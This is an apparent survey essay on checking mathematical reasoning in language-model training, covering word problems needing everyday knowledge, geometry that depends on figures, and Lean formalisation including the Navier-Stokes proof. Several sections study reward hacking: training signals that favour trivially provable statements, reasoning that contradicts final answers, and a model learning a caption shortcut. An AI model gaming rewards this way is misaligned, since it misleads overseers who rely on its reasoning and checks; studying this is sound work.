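The check increases the wrong answer's lead, even though every program's arithmetic is correct. This happens whenever the programs confirm a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones, which is plausible here because a verifier that makes the usual mistake will calculate 10 and reject 8. Even if the programs confirmed all 20 correct rollouts, 8 would win only if they confirmed fewer than 14 of the 44 wrong ones. Because 10 wins instead, training rewards it and makes it more common.

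### How often models get such problems right

Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 213 studies, published up to the end of 2024, that tested language models on word problems. Of these, 146 used GSM8K. In a random sample of 100 GSM8K problems, they found 95 standard, three weird and two contextual problems. In a sample of the same size from SVAMP, another popular collection, 17 were weird and nine non-sensical. SVAMP's answer key has a number for every problem, so a verifiable reward based on it would penalise a model for pointing out that a question makes no sense.

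They then gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, five times each. The first author sorted all 7,175 answers by hand, and a second person independently sorted 8 per cent of them. An answer to a contextual problem was acceptable only if it took the situation into account. For a non-sensical problem, the model had to decline to solve it or repair it with a reasonable assumption. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers on the GSM8K sample and on 39 classic problems from research on how children solve word problems. All but one of those 39 are contextual or non-sensical.

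| Model | GSM8K | Classic problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 71.8 |
| o3 | 98.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 80.0 |

o3 made no mistakes on the full set's 213 standard problems in any of its five attempts. Some of these problems came from PISA, the international school test, and 15-year-olds answer those correctly 41 per cent of the time on average. On contextual problems, o3 took the situation into account in 85 per cent of its answers. It did worse on nonsensical problems, where it simply calculated an answer 29 per cent of the time. The models usually refused to guess the captain's age but often missed subtler faults. In one answer, GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had −3 peaches, noted that this was unusual and carried on.

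The scores on the classic problems could be too high, because researchers have discussed these problems in print for decades and the models may have learned the answers. The scores could also be too low, because the prompt described the task as a mathematical word problem, which encourages models, like pupils, to produce a number.

### Whether models make sense of a problem

Strohmaier and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this, that language models don't make sense of word problems at all. They argue that a model picks each word according to learned probabilities, and so translates a problem directly into a solution without building a picture of the situation. They add that models train mostly on standard problems with a single numerical answer. The point about training is plausible. But knowing that a model writes one word at a time isn't enough to determine what it computes before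 choosing each word.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) examines those computations in Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 80 layers. Qu and Gomes trained simple classifiers to read information from the model's internal state just before it gave an answer. The classifiers could detect names and objects from the story up to about layer 22, but did no better than chance after that. The numbers needed for the calculation appeared at layer 40, and the final answer emerged between layers 40 and 80. Qu and Gomes also swapped internal states between pairs of problems that differed by one operation, and found that the operations were set by layer 36, before the numbers were filled in. This is more orderly than turning keywords and numbers straight into an equation, but the experiment used ordinary school problems, so it can't show whether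 the model would take account of a plank's offcuts.

Qu and Gomes also studied problems containing an irrelevant clause with a number in it. GSM-Symbolic had reported that such clauses reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. Qu and Gomes took problems that Llama got wrong and replaced its internal state for the question with the state from a version containing a harmless clause. Up to layer 22, this restored the right answer almost completely, but by layer 36 it had little effect. The irrelevant clause with a number had disrupted the model's choice of operations. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, corrected 51 per cent of the failed problems, compared with 19 per cent for randomly chosen heads.

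A more direct test of sense-making is to change the situation and see whether the answer changes with it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with everyday decisions in *The Model Says Walk*. They started from a question that spread online in February 2026, in which someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted the question had tried it on four assistants, and all of them recommended walking.

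A model that answers "drive" may have realised that the car has to be there, or it may just favour driving. To separate the two, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" is enough, since a person can carry a lamp. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the action the hidden requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action when the requirement doesn't apply. Then

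selectivity S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model scores 1. A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, even if it gets every question of the car-wash type right by always choosing the cautious action. The table shows four of the ten models tested.

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
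| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models make no sense of situations at all, since all ten scored well above 0 and the best did about as well as people. The remaining failures were mostly on questions where an object has to be present. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose to drive only 46 per cent of the time on average.

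Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 m to 100 km and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. The preference fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but it was lower. Six of the seven models switched to driving between 200 m and 3 km. If they had treated the car's presence as essential, distance would have made no difference. Everyday knowledge influenced their answers, but they weighed it against other cues when it should have determined the answer.

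The plank and water problems would make a good pair of this kind. A model's answer of 8 to the plank problem is much weaker evidence that it used everyday knowledge if it also answers 8 to the water problem.

### Everyday traps and newer models

The 2025 scores are already out of date for the best models. SimpleBench is a set of just over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people averaged 83.7 per cent and Claude Fable scored 81.9. By September 2026 the best models had passed that human average, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5, according to the leaderboard scores in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). Each person answered only 25 questions, so the human average rests on 225 answers and a gap of three points could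 be chance. The standard prompt, reproduced in Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, also helps the models by telling them that they always pick "the most realistic answer", which users don't usually do.

Scores are much lower on SaliTrap, a benchmark from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 1,145 questions describes an impossible task, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models tested, avoiding the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, and eight models scored below 30 per cent. Models failed more often when questions contained more irrelevant numbers. But Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions repeatedly and kept versions that a strong model got wrong, so the scores don't indicate how often models fail in ordinary use.

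Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They took answers in which four models had noticed that the task was impossible but helped anyway, and asked the models again. When they pointed out the trap, or asked about the fact without the task, over 90 per cent of the new answers were right. This is limited support for their claim, because the test covered only answers in which the model had already shown that it knew the fact. It left out answers in which the model never noticed anything wrong. For DeepSeek-R1, those made up 60 per cent of all questions, against 16 per cent where it noticed and complied.

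They also found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible raised scores considerably. But every SaliTrap task is impossible, so a model that became more likely to call any task infeasible would improve just as much. Li and colleagues tested three such instructions on four models using their paired scenarios, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably increased selectivity, by 0.04.

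Reasoning instructions can also lose their effect inside a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when given a short set of reasoning instructions. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts from a working product, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with the other.

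Irrelevant facts can also mislead models that reason at length. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that adding them to Bangla word problems lowered the scores of models specialised in reasoning by 14 to 20 percentage points, though these models were less affected than ordinary ones. The most damaging additions were quantities belonging to someone or something else in the story.

### When a necessary fact is missing

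A problem can also leave out something that nobody could supply from general knowledge. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, made 274 such problems by removing information from complete ones. In one original, a contest has ten questions, and contestants gain 5 points for each right answer and lose 2 for each wrong one. Olivia answers all ten and scores 29, so she got 7 right. The altered version leaves out the point values, and a model typically makes some up and gives a number.

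A program would confirm that number. With 5 points and a penalty of 2, seven right answers give 35 − 6 = 29. With 4 points and a penalty of 7, nine right answers give 36 − 7 = 29. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the problem is a reason to prefer either.

Tong and colleagues scored each response from 0 to 100:

- 0 for silently inventing the missing fact
- 25 for stating an assumption and giving a definite answer
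- 50 for declining to answer
- 75 for a formula containing the unknown quantity
- 100 for asking for the missing fact

GPT-5 had an average score of 20, the best of the nine existing models compared. Since every acceptable response earns at least 50, at most 40 per cent of its responses were acceptable. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may do better.

Training can change this behaviour without changing the architecture, which is another reason to doubt that the behaviour comes from the way models generate text. When Tong and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for asking, giving a formula or declining, its score rose from 23 to 52, whereas rewarding only final answers lowered it. Such training also doesn't have to make a model worse at problems it can solve. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports slightly better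 results on hard mathematics after reinforcement learning on incomplete problems.

### Writing the facts into the program

Someone has to recognize that the plank problem depends on the fact that offcuts of wood don't join up. If they gave the program that fact, it would return 8 for the planks and still return 10 for the water.

Sawing also turns some wood into dust, perhaps 3 mm at each cut. With 2.5 m planks this makes no difference, because half a metre is left over anyway. But a 2 m plank would give one piece of 1 m and another of 99.7 cm, and whether the second counts as a 1 m plank depends on what Steve is building. Because the width of the cut matters only for some lengths and purposes, a programmer can't decide in advance whether to include it. Telling which unstated facts matter is an old problem in artificial intelligence, known as the frame problem.

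Stating the relevant fact helps models that would otherwise miss it. Li and colleagues added a clause giving the hidden requirement and compared its effect with that of an irrelevant clause of the same length. The relevant clause increased Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct choices by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant one did. Most stronger models gained little, since they had rarely missed the requirement. Asking a model to find the facts itself was less useful. When GPT-5.4 had to list the necessary conditions before answering, it did no better where the hidden requirement applied, and it wrongly acted on the requirement about 5 percentage points more often where it didn't apply.

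A checker can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers and told it which hidden requirement each scenario was about, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. In the versions where the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it the correct answer to each question instead, it made no errors, but correct answers aren't available in label-free training.

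## Geometry problems that depend on a diagram

In many geometry problems, the text gives names and lengths, and a figure shows the arrangement of the points. The text alone may fit several arrangements with different answers.

| What the figure shows | What the text may say | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which points lie on which lines | Lines AD and BE cross at P | Whether line CF also passes through P |
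| Order along a line | D lies on line BC | Whether D is between B and C |
| Side of a line | ABD is an equilateral triangle drawn on side AB of triangle ABC | Whether D is on the same side of AB as C |
| Which angle a mark belongs to | The marked angle is 40° | Whether the mark is at B or at C |

By convention, a reader may rely on a diagram for relative positions, such as D lying between B and C, but not for measurements, because textbook figures are often not to scale. An unmarked angle that looks like 90° may well be 85°.

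### One text and two figures

Suppose that, in the text of a problem, D lies on line BC, BC = 6, BD = 2, and A is 5 units from the line. The task is to find the area of triangle ACD. If the figure shows D between B and C, then CD = 4 and the area is 10. If it shows D on the far side of B from C, then CD = 8 and the area is 20.

A model that sees the first arrangement will write `0.5 * (6 - 2) * 5`, which Python evaluates to 10.0. A model that sees the other will write `0.5 * (6 + 2) * 5`, which evaluates to 20.0. Each result matches its written solution.

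A more thorough program does no better. It could place B at (0, 0), C at (6, 0), A at (1, 5) and D at (2, 0) and confirm that every condition in the text holds, but the conditions also hold with D at (−2, 0). General knowledge about wood was enough to settle the planks problem, whereas the position of D is a fact about one drawing, so a checker can't determine it without that drawing.

### From the picture to the solver

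Many geometry systems work in stages. A model looks at the image, picks out relations between the points, and writes them in a formal language. A symbolic solver, which applies fixed rules of geometry, then derives the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving*, trained a model with two billion parameters to do everything before the solver. For each formal description it writes, the reward is

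R = λ₁ · 1[it parses] + λ₂ · 1[the solver finds no contradiction] + λ₃ · 1[the solver reaches the known answer]

where the λs are weights.

If the model places D on the wrong side of B, its description is still grammatical and free of contradictions, so it earns the first two terms. The model may also read the figure correctly but write only that B, C and D are on one line, which omits their order. The solver has no access to the image and reasons correctly from whatever description it receives. Only the last term can expose a misreading, and it doesn't always. If the problem were to find the area of triangle ABD, both arrangements would give 5, and a model that misplaced D would earn the full reward.

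The last term also requires a known answer. Label-free training would have to use a majority vote instead, which would reward the most common way of seeing the figure.

### What geometry solvers can express

The best-known geometry solvers are Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and its successor, AlphaGeometry2, which Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. In their language, the theorem that a triangle PQR with PQ = PR has equal angles at Q and R can be written as

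`triangle p q r; p q = p r ? eqangle q p q r r q r p`

with the conditions before the question mark and the goal after it. The engine starts from the conditions and keeps applying rules until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. When it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point to add to the figure. According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generating Controllable and Solvable Geometry Problem by Leveraging Symbolic Deduction Engine*, the first AlphaGeometry has 68 definitions and 43 rules. One of the rules is

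`perp a b c d, perp c d e f, ncoll a b e ⇒ para a b e f`

If AB and EF are both perpendicular to CD, and A, B and E are not on one line, then AB and EF are parallel. Without the last condition, AB and EF could be the same line.

A person would glance at the figure to check conditions such as whether two points are distinct or three points run clockwise. AlphaGeometry2 draws its own diagram by moving points until they satisfy the formal description. It then checks these conditions on the diagram and records them in its proofs. Chervonyi and colleagues tested the drawing method on 44 problems and got a diagram for 43.

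But the program draws its diagram from the formal description, not the original figure. If the description of the triangle problem specifies only `coll d b c`, meaning that the three points are on one line, the program may draw D on either side of B. In AlphaGeometry2's language, the equation BD + DC = BC could specify that D is between B and C, but whoever translates the problem has to look at the figure and include the equation.

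The first AlphaGeometry's nine basic predicates could express 66 per cent of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 2000 and 2024. AlphaGeometry2 raised this to 88 per cent by adding linear equations between lengths or angles, moving points, and problems that require finding a value. The remaining 12 per cent involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. Chervonyi and colleagues split the 45 problems into 50 tasks, of which AlphaGeometry solved 27 and AlphaGeometry2 solved 42.

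InternGeometry, a language model that can consult a similar engine more than 200 times per problem, solved 44 of the same 50, as Zhao, Shen and colleagues report in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The six it missed are the same six that AlphaGeometry2's language could not express. The main remaining limit on these solvers at this level is therefore which problems they can express.

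These scores don't measure how well a system reads a figure, because IMO geometry problems normally consist of text alone. Even translating the text into a formal language is hard. Gemini, Google's language model, correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that AlphaGeometry2's language can express. The engines can also contain bugs. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) mentions erroneous proofs from AlphaGeometry, possibly caused by programming mistakes, so an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs from the paper's own system by hand.

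### Geometry in Lean

A proof in Lean avoids the risk of a faulty engine, because the kernel checks every step. Lean can also state inequalities and much else that specialised geometry languages can't. But a Lean proof still needs a correct description of the figure. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *MechGeo* that "D lies on BC" can mean that D is anywhere on the line, on the segment including its ends, or strictly between B and C. Each meaning gives a different Lean statement, and Lean may accept all three as well formed.

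Getting Lean to accept a statement as well formed is now nearly a solved problem. *Euclean* (2026) describes a system that sends Lean's error messages back to the model until the statement compiles. With Shen and colleagues' system, 96.7 per cent of 1,400 attempts with seven language models compiled. But when they ran it on 43 past IMO problems, it proved only 29 of the resulting statements. The other 14 were false as written, and the system found a counterexample to each, which Lean confirmed. After experts corrected these statements, the system proved them all.

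Searching for counterexamples improves on checking that a statement compiles. In the triangle problem, suppose the figure shows D between B and C, but the formal version requires only that D be on line BC. The claim that the area is 10 is then false, and D = (−2, 0) is a counterexample. Finding it would reveal that something was missing from the formal version.

Now suppose the figure shows D beyond B, but the formal version puts D between B and C. The claim that the area is 10 is then true, Lean accepts the proof, and no counterexample exists. A search for counterexamples can reveal a description that is too loose, but not one that precisely describes the wrong figure. Shen and colleagues had people audit the IMO statements partly for this reason.

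### What Euclid took from his figures

A proof can also depend on a figure, even when the theorem's statement doesn't. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present PISTIS, a system that translates written proofs into Lean sentence by sentence. They applied it to 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*.

In Proposition 6 of Book I, Euclid states that if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then AB = AC. He supposes that AB is longer, marks D on AB so that DB = AC, and joins D to C. Triangles DBC and ACB now have two pairs of equal sides with equal angles between them, so the triangles are equal. But DBC is smaller than ACB, which is a contradiction.

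Anyone looking at the figure can see that DBC is only a part of ABC. Lean has no figure, so the formal proof of this one sentence has to supply the following facts:

- D lies between A and B.
- C does not lie on line AB.
- The areas of triangles ADC and DBC add up to the area of ABC.
- The area of ADC is greater than zero.

Together they imply that DBC has a smaller area than ABC, which contradicts the equality.

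A script listed 311 assumptions that Euclid's sentences rely on across the 92 propositions and tried to prove each one. It failed on 33. Mao and colleagues count these as gaps, though not all of them concern figures. They also marked 17 gaps of other kinds. One is in Proposition 35 of Book III, about two chords that cross inside a circle. Euclid proves the cases where both chords or neither pass through the centre, but not the case where only one does. This kind of omission is easy to make when each figure shows a single arrangement.

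The same method can catch false claims about a figure. One AI-written proof was about an isosceles triangle with its equal sides extended below the base. It included the claim that the angle between the base and an extended side was a right angle. That angle is always obtuse, and PISTIS proved the claim false.

If the description of a figure is correct, software can now supply many of the facts that people read off the figure, and can report when it fails. PISTIS handled the easier part of the task, because it started from existing formal statements and did not have to interpret images. Human experts also checked that each formal sentence matched Euclid's.

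### Figures written as code

Researchers can test a model's reasoning about figures separately from its vision by giving it the code that draws them. For *GeoGramBench*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 problems in which drawing code replaces the picture. They edited many of the problems because the code revealed the answer. For example, a problem asking for a circle's radius might come with a command that draws a circle of that radius. They fixed such problems by rescaling the coordinates or hiding the number.

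They sorted the problems by the complexity of the figure and tested 19 models, averaging over eight responses to each problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | One or two shapes | Several related shapes | Solids, folding, rotation and similar | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.4 | 84.6 | 39.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 89.1 | 79.1 | 49.1 | 74.0 |
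| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 75.1 | 40.9 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

On the hardest group, GPT-5 found 81 per cent of the lengths but only 19 per cent of the areas and 22 per cent of the volumes. The models did not have to interpret an image, so better vision would not have prevented these errors. Problems about solids may need harder calculations, which would also lower the scores. But Luo and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 problems with drawing code fell as the figures became more complex, and depended little on the official difficulty of the problem. That comparison used only 42 problems. Models newer than GPT-5 probably score higher on the benchmark.

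A figure written as code is also easier to check, because a program can read the coordinates and test whether D is between B and C. It can't do that with a photograph of a textbook page.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Most reinforcement learning for vision models compares only the final answer with a reference. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up, in which a response earns 0.1 for using the required format and 1 if the answer is also correct. The reward does not depend on what the model writes about the image. If a model wrongly writes that D is between B and C, works out an area of 10, and then gives 20 as its final answer, it earns the full reward if the reference answer is 20. Training then makes the whole response more likely, including the false sentence about D.

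Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, trained four vision models in this way and had GPT-5 judge whether the written reasoning led to the final answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a set of visual puzzles, it did not in 16.5 per cent of responses. The final answer was right in most of these (12.9 per cent of all responses) and wrong in the rest (3.6 per cent). They also counted reasoning that never reaches a conclusion, so not every mismatch is a contradiction.

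Zhao and colleagues tracked a model of the same size as it trained on spatial and counting questions. As its accuracy rose, its reasoning and answers generally came to agree less often, though results varied a lot between runs. They also made five published models, trained from the same base, answer without reasoning first. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, this never lowered accuracy by more than 2.3 points and sometimes raised it. The answers to these fairly simple questions therefore seem to depend little on the written reasoning.

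Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and added its score to the reward. On the puzzles, mismatches fell from 16.5 to 3.8 per cent of responses, but accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. The share of responses with consistent reasoning and a wrong answer rose from 21.0 to 22.7 per cent. The classifier reads only text, so a model that misplaces D and reasons consistently from there still gets the full agreement score.

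Zhao and colleagues instead rewarded the model only when its answer was correct and its reasoning agreed with the answer. This kept the reasoning and the answer consistent. But when they also added true and false captions to the training images, to teach the model to check text against the picture, it learned the shortcut of following the captions that happened to be true, since those gave the easiest reward.

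### Better vision and richer languages

One reply is that these difficulties are temporary, because better vision and more expressive formal languages will make most diagram problems checkable. There is good evidence for part of this. Li and colleagues list scores on Geometry3K, a set of school problems with figures, for models that had to produce the answer themselves. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 34.8 per cent, and Kimi-K2.5, from 2026, scored 82.9 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that closed models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much more consistent than the open ones and less easily misled by false captions. They conclude that the mismatch comes from current open-source training, not from the task itself.

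Researchers can even make the reading of a figure checkable. Li and colleagues generate some of their training problems from templates, each of which contains a program that draws the figure and the matching formal description. The correct reading of these figures is known exactly, so a program can compare the model's description with it. This comparison is a better signal than the final answer because it would catch a misplaced D even when the area is correct.

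The method works only for figures that start out as formal descriptions. A scanned worksheet has no such description, so someone has to write one before a program can compare anything. More accurate vision also doesn't determine which visible facts count. If a figure is not to scale, a model would be wrong to use an unmarked angle's measurement, even if it correctly measured the angle as 90°. Richer formal languages can express more problems, but the translator still has to choose among terms such as "between", "on the segment" and "on the line".

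The reply is probably right that most misreadings of textbook-style plane figures will disappear. The ones that remain will be hard to find with a solver, because a solver processes a wrong description exactly as it does a right one. A more promising check is to draw a new figure from the formal description, as AlphaGeometry2 already can, and compare it with the original. In the triangle problem, the new figure would show D on the wrong side of B. Someone or something still has to look at both figures, but spotting a misplaced point is easier than reading the whole figure.

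## Proofs and their translation into formal language

A program can check the answers to most of the diagram problems above by comparing a number with an answer key, but it can't check a proof this way, because the question already states the conclusion. If the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, every rollout will end by stating that the sum is even, whether its argument is good, bad or missing. A majority vote on the last line would be unanimous, so GRPO would leave the model unchanged. Voting on whole arguments would also fail, because no two proofs are likely to match.

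Even when a problem has a short answer, a correct answer doesn't show that the argument is sound. Suppose the task is to find every prime p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime. A model can try the primes below 100, find that only 3 works, and answer 3. The answer is right, but this doesn't rule out a larger prime. The missing argument is that one of p, p + 2 and p + 4 is always divisible by 3, so if all three are prime, one of them must be 3, which is only possible when p = 3. A verifiable reward gives the solution a score of 1 whether or not it includes this argument.

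### What Lean guarantees

Lean can check a proof only if the theorem and the proof are both in its own language. Autoformalisation is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into such a language. A translation is faithful if it means the same as the original. Lean checks the formal proof against the formal statement, but it does not compare either with the original theorem and proof.

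| Question | Does Lean check it? |
|---|---|
| Does the formal proof establish the formal statement? | Yes |
| Does the formal statement mean the same as the written theorem? | No |
| Does the formal proof follow the written proof? | No |
| Is the written proof sound? | No |

Lean's acceptance of a proof is reliable only if Lean itself has no relevant bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to that one and has since been patched. It is less serious because anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired version, but rechecking won't reveal that a proof's formal statement means the wrong thing.

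### Three versions of one theorem

By the extreme value theorem, every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A compact set of real numbers is bounded and includes its boundary, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem. All three assume that f is continuous on K and that K is compact, written in Lean as `ContinuousOn f K` and `IsCompact K`. In their conclusions, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

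| Version | Further assumption | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `K.Nonempty` | `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | True, and the intended theorem |
| B | none | `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | False if K is empty |
| C | `K.Nonempty` | `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | True, but trivial |

Version A requires a single point x where f is at least as large as anywhere else in K. Version C lets x depend on y, so one can always choose x = y. Version C therefore holds even for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where f has no maximum.

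Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Trying to prove them eliminates B but not C, which is by far the easiest to prove. Training that rewards statements a prover can prove would therefore favour C, even though it has lost the theorem's content.

Mohammad and Sheikh describe B as omitting an assumption, but the English sentence omits it too, because mathematicians take for granted that the set isn't empty. B is therefore arguably the more literal translation. A faithful translator has to supply a fact that the author left unstated, as does someone solving the plank problem.

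To detect such errors, Mohammad and Sheikh have a model list claims that should follow from the written theorem and claims that should imply it. A prover then tests these claims against the formal version. They tried this on about 2,000 pairs of written and formal statements, many of which they had deliberately altered. The method caught 90 per cent of the altered statements, with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. A language model acting as judge caught 63 per cent, checking whether a prover could prove the statement caught 41 per cent, and checking only that the statement was well formed caught 11 per cent.

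Their definition counts a formal version as faithful if one can prove it equivalent to the intended statement. But any two provable theorems are equivalent in this sense, since one can prove each without using the other, so version C would count as faithful. In practice, the method can distinguish A from C only because the prover has just 30 seconds for each claim, which may be enough to derive the claim from A but not to prove it from scratch. The paper's abstract also attributes the 41 per cent to a different check from the one in its results, so these figures are best taken as rough.

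### A correct formal proof from a wrong argument

Even with a faithful statement, the formal proof may have little to do with the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is false: at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. The second claim is false as well, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

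They gave this argument to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked the model to write it as a Lean proof. The model returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², where the first factor is non-negative for x ≥ −1 and the second is a square. Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the formal proof is correct, but Lean's acceptance of that proof does not show that the written argument is correct.

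The usual procedure makes it likely that the formal proof will depart from the written one. A model drafts a formal proof using the written one as a guide, sends it to Lean, reads the error messages and tries again until Lean accepts. Any valid proof of the formal statement ends the loop, whether or not it follows the written one. If the written proof contains a real error, the model can finish only by departing from it. Lean may therefore check none of the written proof's steps, even though it checks every step of the formal proof.

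The model's correction helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does harm when the purpose is to mark a student's work, find errors in a published paper, or decide which written solutions a model should learn from.

### The Navier-Stokes mismatch

In the most prominent case, OpenAI proved in September 2026 that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. According to *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's repository of the Lean proofs, for every positive viscosity there is a smooth starting state and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A second theorem establishes much the same result for a fluid whose motion repeats in space.

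OpenAI published a written paper and a formal proof, and the formal proof took another 17 hours to produce and check, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the two proofs and found that some of the intermediate results differ. One is an estimate about an operator N, which takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and its inverse N⁻¹, which undoes this. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m. The two versions are

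written paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. To control the result and its first two derivatives, the paper needs bounds on six derivatives of F, and the Lean version needs bounds on seven. The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more, so it doesn't prove the lemma in the paper.

This mismatch does not suggest a mistake in the paper, and the reason the paper needs only four extra derivatives is easy to follow. F can be split into waves of different frequencies k. Control over m + 4 derivatives makes the waves' amplitudes shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Applying N⁻¹ removes one power of |k| from the denominator and taking m derivatives removes m more, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite if the power is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose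 result that leaves 1/|k|⁴ instead, which requires one more derivative. This weaker estimate is evidently enough for the main theorem, since Lean accepted the whole proof.

The formal proof differs more from the paper's in a second case, a bound on how pressure carries energy through the fluid. It uses a different chain of inequalities and reaches a different bound, which involves a quantity that the paper's bound does not. Neither bound follows easily from the other.

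Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the formal theorem, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They argue that the paper needs ordinary peer review because a mathematician who wants to use its lemma with four derivatives has only the written proof to rely on.

Language models may make the comparison easier. When Bastounis and colleagues directed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma, it found the relevant lines in both texts and explained the mismatch in under four minutes. They still had to check its explanation by hand, a task they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

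### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate faithfully in every case. They start from the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method answers this correctly for all programs. Bastounis and colleagues describe a translation task that is even harder than the halting problem.

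Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with whole-number coefficients. It defines m as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if the equation has no solution for at least one n.

For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, there is no m and no r, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n. But a translator can define m with Lean's `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then m = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity as a true statement about the number 1, even though the original was about a number that doesn't exist.

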